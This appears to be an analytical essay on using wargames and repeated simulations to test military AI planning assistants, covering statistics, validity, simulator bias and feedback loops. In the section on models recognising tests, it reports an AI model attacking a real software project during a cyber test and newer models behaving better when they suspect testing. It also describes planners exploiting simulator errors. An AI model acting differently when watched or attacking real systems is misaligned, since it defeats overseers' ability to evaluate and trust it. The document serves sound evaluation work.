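Payne's rules offer some support for League and Dawson. Each turn, the side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so escalation may be good play. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in a second way, because players described moves in their own words instead of choosing from a menu, and they say they don't know which difference mattered.

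They propose an experiment with one scenario, one fixed version of a model and a few hundred runs. With 300 runs, it could look like this:

| | Players set their own goals | Game sets the goals |
|---|---|---|
| **Moves from a menu** | 75 runs | 75 runs |
| **Free-form moves** | 75 runs | 75 runs |

If nuclear use is common in the right-hand column and rare in the left, the goals matter. If it is common in the top row and rare in the bottom, the menu matters. If it is common only in the top right-hand cell, it depends on the goals and the menu together. With 150 runs in each column, the margin of error for each column's share is at most 8 percentage points, which is small enough to detect an effect as large as the one League and Dawson saw.

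The experiment should include more than one goal. "Resolve the dispute on its terms" leaves little room for compromise, and a goal such as making future clashes less likely might produce no escalation. The explanations may be compatible, because a demanding goal could trigger patterns the model learned from Cold War texts. Testing human players with the same goals would help to separate the explanations. If people escalated just as often, the game would be the more likely cause. One reason to check is that *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) found that, in its simulations, the actions of both human participants and models became more severe from the first round to the second.

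### A more precise wrong answer

Running a game many times reduces random error but doesn't correct a mistake that is the same in every run. League and Dawson compare such a mistake to a butcher's thumb on the scale. Weighing the steak a hundred times gives a very precise weight, but it is still wrong.

If a simulation is wrong by b on average, the typical error after n runs is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

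Suppose a plan would really succeed 70% of the time, but the simulation gives it 90% because it ignores how much darkness slows a column. The estimated success rate is typically off by 22 points after ten runs and still off by 20 after a thousand. The margin of error shrinks from 19 points to 2, so the tester would become far more confident in an estimate that is barely more accurate, reporting a success rate between 88% and 92%.

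Agreement between runs can also make a result look more reliable than it is. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the situation in the game, apparently because the model was reproducing the historical events.

Using several models can expose a bias specific to one of them. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) removed each model from the results in turn and found that the main pattern remained, so no single model was responsible for it. This check can't reveal a bias that all the models share, so League and Dawson want comparisons with something outside the models, such as human play, historical cases or games with a known mathematical solution.

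### Plans that exploit the simulator

Simulator errors are more dangerous when a program searches for the best plan. If the simulator ignores that darkness slows movement, a planner that tries 500 plans and keeps the fastest will tend to pick one that moves mostly at night, because the error makes those plans look fast. Searching through more plans gives it more chances to find one that benefits from the error. Developers can cause the same problem by revising a tool after every game on the same scenario.

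*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several language-model agents plan air attacks by looking for routes, estimating losses and coordinating the bombers and fighters. A two-dimensional simulator then runs each plan repeatedly against air defences. Against a basic opponent, the agents' plans succeeded in 86% of runs, compared with 72% for plans that a single model wrote in one step.

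The team also built a stronger opponent by training a language model on simulator records to predict where the attacking aircraft would go. It predicted this much more accurately than general-purpose models did, which makes it a harder opponent within the simulator. But it can't correct the simulator's mistakes, because it learned aircraft movement from the same simulator.

A plan's score depended heavily on the opponent. One plan succeeded in 62% of runs against defenders with no prediction model, 90% against defenders using a model with ordinary training, and 53% against defenders using the final version. Some of this variation may be luck. The paper lists 100 runs as its setting, but all seven plans' scores against the ordinary model are multiples of 10%, which suggests only ten runs each. With ten runs, a plan with a true success rate of 62% would score 90% or more about 6% of the time.

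A planner could exploit the simulator's missile rule. The chance of a hit falls steadily with distance but is still above zero at the missile's maximum range, then drops to exactly zero just beyond it. If the chance at maximum range is 20%, an aircraft there can become perfectly safe from the missile by flying a few metres further out. A planner that searches thousands of routes may well find one that stays just outside the maximum range. A real pilot would stay much further away, because nobody knows an enemy missile's range to the metre. The tester can check whether a plan depends on this cutoff by increasing the missiles' range by 5% and running the same plan again. If its success rate collapses, the plan was relying on the simulator's exact missile range.

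Huang and colleagues also compared the simulator's ranking of seven plans with a ranking by human experts. The rankings matched except that the experts reversed the top two plans. Huang and colleagues treat the simulator's order as correct and conclude that expert judgement can't fully replace simulation. But the experts may have been right about those two plans, and only evidence from outside the simulator could show which order is correct.

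### Choosing the games that people should play

Panda and Reddie, like NATO Allied Command Transformation, reserve the word "wargame" for games with human players. League and Dawson reply that machines' decisions are worth studying too, since commanders will increasingly use machines to help them decide. A headquarters can benefit from mass AI runs without settling this dispute. In Turn Zero, Moorhouse proposes using many quick AI runs to explore the options and suggest which branches matter, followed by a few well-designed human games on those branches.

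Suppose the brigade has run its ford plan 1,000 times with AI players and can run four games with human players. The first could follow the most common course of events. The second could examine a serious failure, such as Red hearing the engines and shelling the ford. The third could start from a position where the result depended on the prompt's wording or on which model played, because the AI runs did not settle the outcome there. Each game can start from a saved position shortly before the decisive turn, which may reduce a three-day game to an afternoon. The players should not know what the models did.

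Analysts can then check the AI runs against the human games. If the AI Red shelled the ford in 30% of its runs, but several experienced Red commanders consider the same situation and none would shell it, analysts should find out why. The commanders may know that firing would reveal where the guns are, or they may have overlooked a good move. Until the analysts know the reason, they shouldn't present the 30% as the chance of shelling in a real battle.

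The fourth game should start from the beginning and ignore the AI results, because mass runs can only supply situations that the models reach. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France would not have kept its forces at home in any number of runs.

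## Judging how far a result holds outside the game

Suppose the brigade has finished its games, and the staff with the assistant secured the crossing six hours sooner than the staff without it. The division commander now has to decide whether every brigade should take the assistant on its next deployment. The six-hour gain is a good reason to do so only if the game resembled a real operation in the respects that made the assistant useful.

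*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a guide by CNA and the Naval War College to the ways games fail, uses Perla's definition of validity. A game is valid to the extent that its process and results represent real problems rather than problems the game created. If the bridging equipment arrives late because the staff put it at the back of the column, the problem is real, but if the cause is that the game's map shows a good road as a farm track, the delay is an artefact of the game. Moorhouse's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (Turn Zero, 2026) adds a further possibility, that the result came from "just this team on this day".

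### Six conditions for carrying a result over

**Players** should resemble the people who will use the tool. Weuve and colleagues warn that players in roles above their experience tend to slip back into working at the level they know. A captain playing the brigade's operations officer may spend the game moving single companies, so an assistant that is good at such details will seem more useful than it would to a real operations officer. The tester can check for this by comparing the assistant's effect on experienced and inexperienced players. If it helps lieutenants find four more critical points in an order but majors only one more, a trial with lieutenants will overstate its benefit to a staff of majors, however many lieutenants take part.

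The **scenario** can favour the tool's strengths. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, describes a large Naval War College game in 2000 in which Blue had to decide fast to avoid catastrophic losses. A few experts played the national leadership, and under pressure from the game's directors they made quick, aggressive decisions. Blue struck first and won decisively, and the game's report praised the speed of command that computer networks had made possible. Rubel, who watched the game, thought its political setting too unrealistic to support that judgement. Similarly, a planning assistant that saves three hours would look valuable in a game where approval comes at once, but it would matter less if the finished plan had to wait overnight for a minister's approval. Game designers can check for this problem by including a scenario in which the tool's main advantage should bring little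 benefit.

**Data** go out of date. In an essay printed in the *Wargame Pathologies* guide, Rubel recalls that Blue's air commanders in a student game kept complaining about their results. The staff found that the simulation gave Blue's tactical aircraft only 25% effectiveness at night. That rule dated from before aircraft had infrared imaging and night-vision goggles, and no later update had changed it. To guard against this, the tester can list the few numbers on which the result depends, find the source and date of each, and replay the decisive turns with higher and lower values.

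The range of values tested should be wide. In *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, a report for the Military Operations Research Society (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), John Hanley cites comparisons in which data from structured exercises and from combat differed by factors of three, five, seven or more. If the assistant's advantage disappears when the ford takes 10 vehicles an hour instead of 20, the commander should be told this along with the six-hour figure.

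The **opponent** has to be trying to win. Rubel observes that Red players can become cynical when the organisers keep forbidding reasonable moves, and may then stop taking the game seriously. If the assistant's plan beats them, it will still be recorded as a win. After the game, the tester should ask Red privately what it would have done if no moves had been forbidden, and have another team play out the best of its answers.

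Rubel also finds that players take more risks than they would with real lives at stake. In Cold War games, Blue often lost groups of amphibious ships because players had left them exposed. Players also know that the game will end, so they have no reason to save forces for later fighting. An assistant can therefore recommend committing the whole reserve on the last turn without penalty. Hiding which turn is the last and scoring the forces that remain will help, but neither reproduces the strain of command in combat. A field exercise comes somewhat closer, because real drivers will be left waiting at a river if the assistant's march timings are wrong.

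Finally, the **tool version** in the game has to be the one the brigades will get, with the same instructions and access to data. A vendor may bring its newest model to the test and later install an older one approved for the classified network. Testers can check for this by recording the version and settings used in the game and comparing them with what is installed.

A result that fails one of these conditions can support only a narrower claim, such as "the assistant helped lieutenants on an unclassified network," but that claim may still be true and useful.

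### Can a game predict, or prove, anything?

Wargamers have long disagreed about what kind of knowledge games produce. Rubel holds that a game can never truly predict. He relies on Hanley's scale, which ranks problems by how much about them is unknown. The scale runs from engineering problems whose elements are all known, through problems with known odds and contests that depend on an opponent's choices, to problems where nobody can list all the important factors or how they interact. Rubel places war in this last group. An engineer can trust a calculation of what a bridge will bear because the formulas and materials are well understood. A game about a battle at that bridge can only be what Rubel calls "indicative", meaning that it shows what might happen and what might cause it.

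Rubel is especially wary of counting how often a finding or event recurs across games. One large military organisation gave a finding more weight the more games it appeared in, but the findings were mostly the opinions of senior experts, and the same experts attended game after game. Counting events can also mislead. In an example Rubel invents, two games end with several ships of a new class sunk, which suggests that the class is vulnerable, but in one of the games the umpires sank the ships on purpose to see how headquarters would handle the reports.

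In *Why Wargaming Works*, Perla and McGrady (2011) argue that the value of games lies in their effect on the players. Because players have to act and then live with the consequences, a game gives them a "synthetic experience" that prepares them for crises quite unlike the one they played. Perla and McGrady consider it impossible to replicate such a game the way one reruns a simulation.

Perla and McGrady also show how players can draw the wrong lesson from a vivid experience. In June 2001, former governors and other senior figures played Dark Winter, a game about a smallpox attack on the United States. It assumed that each patient would infect ten others, which Perla and McGrady consider far too many. At that rate, one case leads to 1,000 new cases in the third round of infection, compared with 27 if each patient infects three others. After the game, Sam Nunn, the former senator who played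 the president, told Congress that the country was unprepared. That may well have been true, but the players' desperation was not evidence for it, because their desperation came largely from the assumed infection rate.

Researchers on the other side want to run games as experiments. They have many groups play the same game, change one feature for a random half of them, and compare the halves. In *Next-generation wargames* (*Science*, 2018), Andrew Reddie and colleagues proposed online games with enough players that analysts could treat the results statistically and other researchers could replicate them. In his 2024 lecture slides for ISODARCO, a school on arms control, Reddie adds that games, unlike surveys, capture how opponents react to each other.

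Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, also argue that games can test theories as well as suggest them. They emphasise the ecological validity of games, meaning that the players' situation resembles the one in which real decisions are made. They treat recruitment, bias and generalisability as problems that a researcher can manage, but some of these problems remain unsolved. The open questions in Reddie's slides include whether ordinary players behave like elite ones, and whether a digital game gives the same results as one on a table. An experiment with 2,000 volunteers could measure an effect very precisely without showing whether elite players would behave the same way.

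Hanley rejects the common objection that nobody can repeat a game. He distinguishes a game from a single play of it, just as baseball differs from the match between the Yankees and the Astros on 18 October 2017. No two matches are alike, so one match is a poor guide to the score of the next, but that doesn't make baseball a poor test of baseball players.

The two sides disagree less about tests of planning tools than they seem to, because Rubel makes an exception for staff work. The battle in a game is simulated, but the officers really read reports, argue, and write orders. He therefore accepts that analysts can treat data on command and control as experimental data, though with less confidence if the game was played only once. He cites an experiment that used repeated plays of a simple game to study how teams share information. Perla co-wrote the report on it.

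The time the brigade's staff took to plan, the limits it missed and the errors it corrected are observations of real work, but the six hours saved at the river came from a model of war. So the experimenters' argument is stronger on whether the assistant changed the staff's work, and Rubel's is stronger on whether the brigade would get across a defended river.

The simulation can still distort the staff work. Rubel describes a large game in which the shared electronic map sometimes showed several enemy units as one symbol and, when the umpires fell behind, left destroyed units in place. The players didn't know why the map was wrong and stopped trusting it altogether. An analyst might have concluded that commanders distrust shared maps. If the brigade's assistant draws its information from the game's map, the map's faults may likewise affect how much the officers trust the assistant.

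A game result can be useful even if it predicts nothing. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese naval staff played through their plan to attack the island, and the umpires restored a carrier that American bombers had sunk in the game. Historians often cite this as arrogance, but Rubel defends it because the hit came from a lucky dice roll for a type of bomber that rarely hit ships. He thinks the serious mistake was the planners' response when someone asked during the game what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers while they were raiding Midway. The planners apparently ignored the question and did not even add searches in that direction, and the ambush took place in the real battle. The game had given no probability of an ambush, but the question alone was reason enough to send a few more search aircraft.

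### Games that only look valid

In 2017, the Military Operations Research Society brought together seventeen people with long experience of wargames, including Perla and Hanley, in a group chaired by Downes-Martin. The group worked from the hypothesis that the opposite of a valid and useful game is one that appears valid and leads a decision-maker to choose badly. It asked half its members how they would deliberately design such a game.

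Their recipes would be easy to use in a game that tests a planning assistant. The designer could end the game before the plan's supply problems appear, leave out competing solutions, put the product's advocates on the refereeing team, and choose players who know too little to notice. The report could then omit whatever didn't fit the desired result. A tester can turn each recipe into a question, such as whether the game was long enough for the brigade to run out of fuel.

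Downes-Martin and colleagues also borrow three risk factors from research on scientific fraud: the people involved believe they already know the answer, their careers depend on it, and others can't exactly reproduce the work. All three can easily be present when an officer who championed a purchase organises its only test. They are a good reason to have outsiders examine the assumptions, data and analysis, though they don't show that anyone cheated. The group also advises that the sponsor should neither lead Blue nor referee, and play Red if possible.

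Some of the group's other ideas are weaker. One member wrote that a game should count as valid if the sponsor leaves "feeling fed and objectives met". By that standard, a game that completely deceived its sponsor would pass. The group's joint definition of validity is stricter, because it requires honest and complete reporting. But the group also recommends keeping a game as consistent as possible with the sponsor's preconceptions, so that the sponsor will accept the findings, without letting those preconceptions drive the design. Doing both would be hard in a test of a tool the sponsor already likes.

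Weuve and colleagues divide a game into ten elements, including the scenario, the data, the players and the analysis, and list failures and questions for each. One failure is "declaring victory", which means claiming in the analysis that the game validated the concept, as officials did after Millennium Challenge. Weuve and colleagues think a game raises issues for further study but doesn't supply proven lessons.

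Both lists come from practitioners' memories of games that went wrong, and Weuve and colleagues say their approach is not strictly scientific. Nobody has measured how many bad games such checklists catch. But the checklists take little effort to use, and many of the faults they describe, such as a number in the data that can't be traced to a source, are easy to look for.

### What a clean record is worth

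Suppose two officers check 20 of the assistant's outputs against the sources and find no hallucination (an invented fact presented as true). It is tempting to conclude that the assistant doesn't hallucinate. But if it hallucinates in a share p of its outputs, it will still produce n clean ones in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, provided the outputs are independent. The usual upper limit is the rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

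$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Clean outputs in a row | The true rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A handy approximation is 3/n. The first row doesn't mean that the rate is probably 14%, only that 20 clean outputs can't rule it out. To find the number needed for a 1% limit, the tester solves 0.99ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 299.$$

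Whether 1% is low enough depends on how the staff uses the tool. At that rate, a staff that takes 200 outputs during an operation would expect two hallucinations. An invented road name might do no harm, but a brigade that relies on an invented fuel depot could run out of fuel and have to stop.

The formula also assumes that the officers notice every hallucination. If they catch only half, 20 apparently clean outputs are compatible with a true rate of about 28%. The tester can measure the share they catch by slipping outputs with known errors into the pile and counting how many the officers find.

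### Six thousand answers to twenty problems

Outputs are often far from independent. In DASH-2, the Air Force experiment on matching weapons to targets, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, but Henley reported that these covered about 20 problems, or around 300 solutions per problem. If a tool wrongly treats the sky over one target as clear, many of its 300 solutions for that target may rely on the same unsuitable weapon.

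Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, between answers to the same problem. At 0, the validity of one answer gives no clue to the validity of the next. At 1, all the answers to a problem are valid or all are invalid. If N answers are spread evenly over the problems, with m for each, they carry as much information about the tool's overall success rate as this number of independent answers:

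$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the 6,000 answers are worth

$$\frac{6{,}000}{1 + 299 \times 0.5} \approx 40.$$

Henley did not report a correlation, so 0.5 is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Correlation between answers to one problem | 6,000 answers are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 |
| 0.1 | 194 |
| 0.5 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 |

Suppose graders find 70% of the answers valid. The margin of error would be about 1 percentage point with 6,000 independent answers, but about 14 points with 40. Generating more answers to the same 20 problems would barely help. At a correlation of 0.5, two answers per problem, or 40 in all, provide as much information as 27 independent answers, and the other 5,960 add the equivalent of only 13 more. To match 300 independent answers, the organisers would need at least 150 problems.

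The same formula applies to games. If ten pairs of staffs all play the bridge mission, and the assistant's effects within one mission have a correlation of 0.5, they give about as much information about missions in general as two pairs playing unrelated missions. A headquarters with time for ten pairs should spread them over several missions. Epstein draws on generalisability theory, a branch of statistics that splits the variation in scores by source, such as the judge, the occasion or the task. A tester can do the same for staffs, missions, Red teams and referees, then use the next games to sample more of whichever accounts for the most variation.

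### When the model is replaced

Companies now replace their models within months, while a headquarters may need most of a year to plan a set of games, play them and analyse the results. By then, the tested version may no longer be on sale. Slow approval can also make a model old before testing begins. When the US Army War College ran its games with Donovan in July 2025, the underlying model was fourteen months old, so the findings about it were out of date from the start.

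A record of clean outputs is evidence only about the version of the assistant that produced them. If the assistant produced 300 clean outputs in September and the vendor replaced the model in October, the count restarts at zero. The new version may well be better, but the old outputs can't show that. Even an unchanged model can behave differently if the vendor rewrites its standing instructions or connects it to another database.

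Findings go out of date at different speeds, depending on what they are about. The finding that an assistant guesses movement times may stop being true once the developers connect a calculator. The finding that officers who watch a second screen miss events on the map will probably outlast several models, because it is about people and the layout of the room. Findings about how long an officer needs to check a plan fall somewhere in between, because that time depends on how the tool presents its sources. A report on a test should therefore state the exact version tested, the date, and, for each finding, what change would make it worth testing again.

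Repeating every game for every new version of the AI would be far too expensive. A headquarters can instead keep a few hundred written problems and run both the old and new versions on them. Suppose the old version makes serious errors in 30 of 300 outputs and the new one in 12. That drop, from 10% to 4%, is unlikely to be due to chance. But the headquarters still doesn't know whether staffs will plan better, because officers may check less carefully once errors become rare. It can test that with a short game on a decisive part of the plan.

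Replacing models also makes it harder to pool results. If twenty wargames over two years each compare one pair of staffs, they will probably involve several generations of models. Their average describes the effect of AI assistants over that period, not the effect of the current version. Analysts should record the version used in each game and look for a trend across versions before they report one average.

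### When the model recognises a test

Human players take more risks because they know they are in a game. A language model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on replays of a cyber test in which a Claude model had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate may therefore mean that the newer models are safer, or that they behave better when they suspect a test.

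The institute studied attacks on software, so its findings don't show how planning assistants behave, but they are a good reason to check, because a wargame is easy to recognise. The countries have invented names, the orders mention turns and Blue and Red, and the documents are more complete than real ones would be. An assistant that recognises the game might add warnings that it would leave out of routine work, or recommend bolder attacks because nobody will die.

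To look for such an effect, the tester can write the same planning problem in two ways. One version uses the vocabulary of a game, and the other looks like ordinary work, with plausible names, untidy attachments and no mention of turns. Suppose the assistant invents a fact in 4 of 200 outputs for the game version and 16 of 200 for the ordinary one. Testing only the game version would then understate the rate of such errors in ordinary work by a factor of four. The tests should run on an isolated copy of the system, so that nobody mistakes a test order for a real one.

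Equal results in the two versions are reassuring but not conclusive, because the model may have recognised both as tests, or neither. The absence of any mention of a test is also weak evidence, because the model need not write down everything that influences its answer. In the institute's replays, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate, so a label alone may not change behaviour. A further check is to compare the error rate in the game with the rate in a random sample of the assistant's outputs from routine staff work.

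### Matching the claim to the evidence

The commander's question about the assistant combines several claims that need different kinds of evidence. In the table, a series means several games with the same version of the assistant but different staffs, missions and Red teams. In a controlled trial, many staffs take part, a randomly chosen half get the assistant, and the graders don't know which staffs had it.

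| Claim | One game | A series of games | A controlled trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| A staff using the assistant can overlook its bridging equipment. | Yes, if it happened | Yes, if it happened | Yes, if it happened |
| The same mistake occurs with other staffs and missions. | No | Yes | Only if the trial varies the missions |
| Staffs with the assistant make the mistake about 20% of the time. | No | Roughly, if there are enough comparable games | Yes, for similar staffs and missions |
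| The assistant makes staffs plan faster or miss fewer limits. | No | Only if each game has a control arm | Yes, for similar staffs and missions |
| The assistant hallucinates in fewer than 1% of its outputs. | No | Only with about 300 independent, checked outputs and no hallucinations | Only with about 300 independent, checked outputs and no hallucinations |
| The next version will do at least as well. | No | No | No, it needs a new test |
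| A brigade with the assistant will win a real river crossing. | No | No | No |

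## Feeding results back into the tool and the staff

One bad plan in one game is reason to look for the cause, even though it doesn't show how often the assistant fails. The players review the game, someone logs each failure, the testers find its cause, and the developers or the staff fix it. The testers then repeat the failed case and, if the failure doesn't recur, run a new game on a **held-out scenario**, which the developers have never seen.

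Suppose the brigade's assistant sends 40 tanks on a 150-kilometre detour through the hills so that they reach the river unseen. On that ground each tank burns 10 litres a kilometre, so the detour takes

$$40 \times 150 \times 10 = 60{,}000 \text{ litres}.$$

The battalion has only 48,000. Its tanks stop after 120 kilometres, and Red keeps the bridge.

### From the review to the log

The US Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013) describes a discussion in which soldiers "discover for themselves what happened" and work out how to do better. A facilitator outlines the plan and then leads the group through what took place. If software produced part of the plan, the group also needs the saved log, because nobody will remember exactly what the assistant proposed.

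In the fuel case, the log shows that the assistant proposed the detour at 19:40 and the operations officer accepted it at 19:55. The supply officer received the finished order at 21:10 and assumed that someone had checked the fuel. The tanks stopped at 02:30. The assistant proposed an impossible plan, and the staff failed to notice the problem in almost seven hours. These two failures need separate entries because they may need different fixes.

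Software can help with the review. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes a tool for replaying missions that people and AI agents carry out together. It shows both points of view in synchronised video, marks when the AI made decisions, and uses a language model to answer questions about the AI's behaviour. In one example, a reviewer tried to find out why the AI had kept doing something unnecessary by asking which part of its decision tree it had been in. A decision tree is a fixed set of rules, so the reviewer can check the answer. A planning assistant built on a language model has no such tree. Its explanation of why it ignored the fuel, for example, may be plausible but wrong, so the log should record it as a guess to test.

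Each entry needs the order, the version of the tool, the position in the game, the faulty output, what a sound output would have been, and a label for the type of fault. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested a form of after-action review in which people go through an AI's decisions and say what happened, why, and what should change. Participants who used it were better at finding the AI's faults. The researchers suspect that labelling the faults helped by encouraging people to look beyond single instances. For example, the label "resource limit ignored" connects tanks that stopped on turn four with last month's plan that ran out of ammunition.

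### Finding the cause

The same bad plan could have come from any of seven places.

| Cause | What may have gone wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The supply list still showed last week's 70,000 litres. | Compare the list with the stock in the game. |
| Model | The assistant guessed the fuel total instead of calculating it. | Supply the correct total and rerun. |
| Software | The program cut off the supply annex because the packet was too long. | Read the text that reached the model. |
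| Prompt | The officer asked for the fastest hidden route and didn't mention fuel. | Add the limit and rerun. |
| Workflow | The supply officer saw the plan only after its approval. | Compare the times in the log. |
| Training | The operations officer believed that the assistant always checks fuel. | Ask the officer in private. |
| The game | The simulator used twice the tanks' real fuel consumption. | Trace the figure to its source. |

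The testers should first check whether the game caused the failure. If the simulator's figure is wrong, the plan was sound, and correcting the assistant would teach it to avoid a problem that exists only in the game.

If the data and the simulator are correct and the model received the whole annex, the testers go back to the saved position at 19:40 and run the assistant 20 times with each of several changes.

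| Change | Plans over the fuel limit, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| The prompt says to stay within the available fuel | 12 |
| The supply annex comes first in the packet | 13 |
| A calculator supplies the fuel needed for each route | 2 |

Only the calculator made a clear difference. The drop of one or two plans with the new prompt or the new order of documents could easily be chance. So the assistant's main fault was guessing at quantities, as Donovan did in the War College's games. A calculator won't fix the staff's failure, which happened because the plan reached the supply officer late.

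After DASH-2, General Claude gave an infrared weapon for a cloudy day as an example of a bad recommendation. Missing data may have been the cause. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron hosting the sprints, said that some wrong decisions arose because the Air Force had not provided any weather variables. If so, a much better model could have made the same choice. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, took the tools' inaccurate results and missed messages as a sign that the service should organise its data better. Claude told The War Zone that two weeks left too little time "to build in the checks and balances". With more time, developers might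 have noticed that the weather data was missing and asked for it.

### Repairing, repeating and testing on something new

The developers connect the assistant to a calculator that works out the fuel for every route. One sound plan on a rerun of the failed case is not enough to close the entry, because an intermittent fault will often disappear on the next run without any repair. For example, a version that ignores fuel in 30% of runs would still pass a single rerun 70% of the time. The testers therefore need to know how often the old version failed. Here it failed in 14 of 20 runs, so it would pass three reruns in a row only about 3% of the time (0.3³).

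The comparison also assumes that only the repair has changed. That may be false if the vendor has updated the model in the meantime, or if the assistant has kept notes from the earlier game. Such assumptions are easy to miss. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) collected 240 testing practices and identified eight assumptions about the system under test that underlie them, as a step towards working out what testers would have to show when one fails.

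Testers also have to run the repaired version on cases that the old version handled well. Suppose one old plan sent the tanks 150 kilometres with a refuelling stop halfway. The new calculator ignores the stop, compares the whole distance with the fuel on hand, and rejects a plan that would work. A tester who reran only the case that had originally failed would report that the repair worked, and officers would soon learn to ignore the assistant's fuel warnings.

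The testers then run both versions on 60 held-out planning orders, which are set in other countries and involve other forces.

| Held-out orders | Old version: plans over the limit | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks or trucks run short of fuel | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Helicopters run short of fuel, with stocks given in pounds | 14 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Ammunition or water runs short | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

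The repair works for vehicles in places the developers had never seen. It may have helped a little with helicopters, though a difference of five plans could be chance. It did not help with ammunition or water. The log entry should stay open because it records the fault as "resource limit ignored", and the developers fixed only the fuel calculations.

Once the developers have studied the helicopter failures, those orders are no longer held out, and the next version must be tested on new ones. Reusing orders to choose between versions also gives misleading scores, even if the developers see nothing but the scores. As with the seven tools in DASH-3, the best of seven equally good versions will score well above its true rate by luck. A headquarters should keep a stock of unused orders, use each one for a single decision about the tool, and then give it to the developers.

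The last step is a live game on another held-out scenario, because only a game can show whether the staff now catches the assistant's remaining errors.

### What improved between the Air Force's sprints

Developers fix their tools faster in the DASH sprints than in any other published military test of planning tools. According to DefenseScoop, the battle managers first play a scenario with their usual software while the developers watch. The developers then write code for two weeks and test it in 45-minute simulations that resemble the first scenario, often sitting beside the operators, who tell them what is wrong. Mohan said the tools improved visibly from the first demonstration to the last.

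The best-known improvement is only a forecast, made after DASH-2, that a single fix would raise one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Nobody has measured this improvement. If the forecast was right, one fault caused at least two thirds of the tool's invalid recommendations, which is a good reason to look for shared causes before repairing outputs one by one. But there were only about 20 problems, so if the recommendations were spread evenly over them, a gain of 20 percentage points is equivalent to getting four more problems right. The fix might also make some valid recommendations invalid.

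DASH-3 didn't settle the matter, because it gave the tools a different job. Each 2025 sprint dealt with one function: deciding what action to take against a target, choosing a weapon, or building a whole course of action. The rise from 70% in DASH-2 to 97% in DASH-3 therefore doesn't measure progress. DASH-3 didn't properly retest the weather problem either, since people announced the weather by hand. Henley reported that the DASH-3 tools considered fuel when they built plans, which is encouraging for cases like the stranded tanks, but gave no separate figure for how often they got the fuel right.

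In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three functions in an event called MASH. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes a chain in which one tool recommended actions, another ranked weapons for them, and a third added the supporting forces. Different companies' tools exchanged data through software from the Air Force Research Laboratory. Chaining tools adds a new kind of failure, because mistakes in one tool's output carry into the next. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and nobody corrects mistakes between steps, the chain is right about 73% of the time (0.9³). A log for such a system has to save what each tool passed to the next.

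Elizabeth Frost, the laboratory's lead for MASH, reported a "remarkable increase" in the number and quality of courses of action during the second week, and credited the developers' quick changes. Captain Adam Sochia said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now do five or six in that time. These claims come from announcements that give no scores or error rates. The operators had also had a week's practice, which may explain some of the gain. Running the first week's version again on the last day would have separated the effect of practice from that of the developers' changes. In July, Ohlund told reporters that the analysis was not finished, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

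Another DASH followed in July 2026, with better measurement. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that software assessed runs with and without the companies' tools as they happened, and showed the results to developers and operators after each trial. A developer could see the same day that a change had made things worse. The Air Force has not published the scores, so outsiders don't know how large the tools' effect was. Developers who see live scores may also be tempted to improve only what is being scored. To check for this, the squadron, which writes its own scenarios, could easily keep one back from the companies until the last afternoon.

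Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the companies' tools from DASH-3 was ready for operational use. The sprints mainly produce requirements that the Air Force can use to buy software. Finney said the aim was to show that a process had improved, not that one company's product was better than another's. The sprints are therefore more useful for writing a contract than for certifying a particular tool.

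### COA-GPT, from a computer game to Fort Irwin

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) has the clearest published measurement of the effect of feedback, though it dates from early 2024 and was made under narrow conditions. Goecks and Waytowich had a version of GPT-4 plan an attack across a river by 16 friendly units in a military adaptation of the computer game StarCraft II. In a first message of feedback, they told it to have both aviation units attack the enemy's aircraft. In a second, they specified which bridge the scout should take, with map coordinates, and told it to have most of the other units advance on the enemy's artillery in two groups.

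The average score rose after the feedback and varied less. The best version scored within 3.4% of a human expert who controlled the units throughout the battle. Even after feedback, COA-GPT's plans led to the loss of more friendly units than those of the expert or the older AI systems. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this may be because COA-GPT gave orders only at the start, while the others could react during the battle.

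The messages measurably improved the plan, but they contained part of the answer for that map and didn't change the model. The next plan it wrote from scratch would have started with the same weaknesses. In the fuel case, telling the assistant "use the northern road, it's shorter" would also fix tonight's plan but leave the fault in place.

The 50 simulations for each version are also weaker evidence than 50 independent tests would be, because the team ran five plans ten times each in a game with little randomness. The enemy defended fixed positions, and the team left other terrain and a cleverer enemy to future work.

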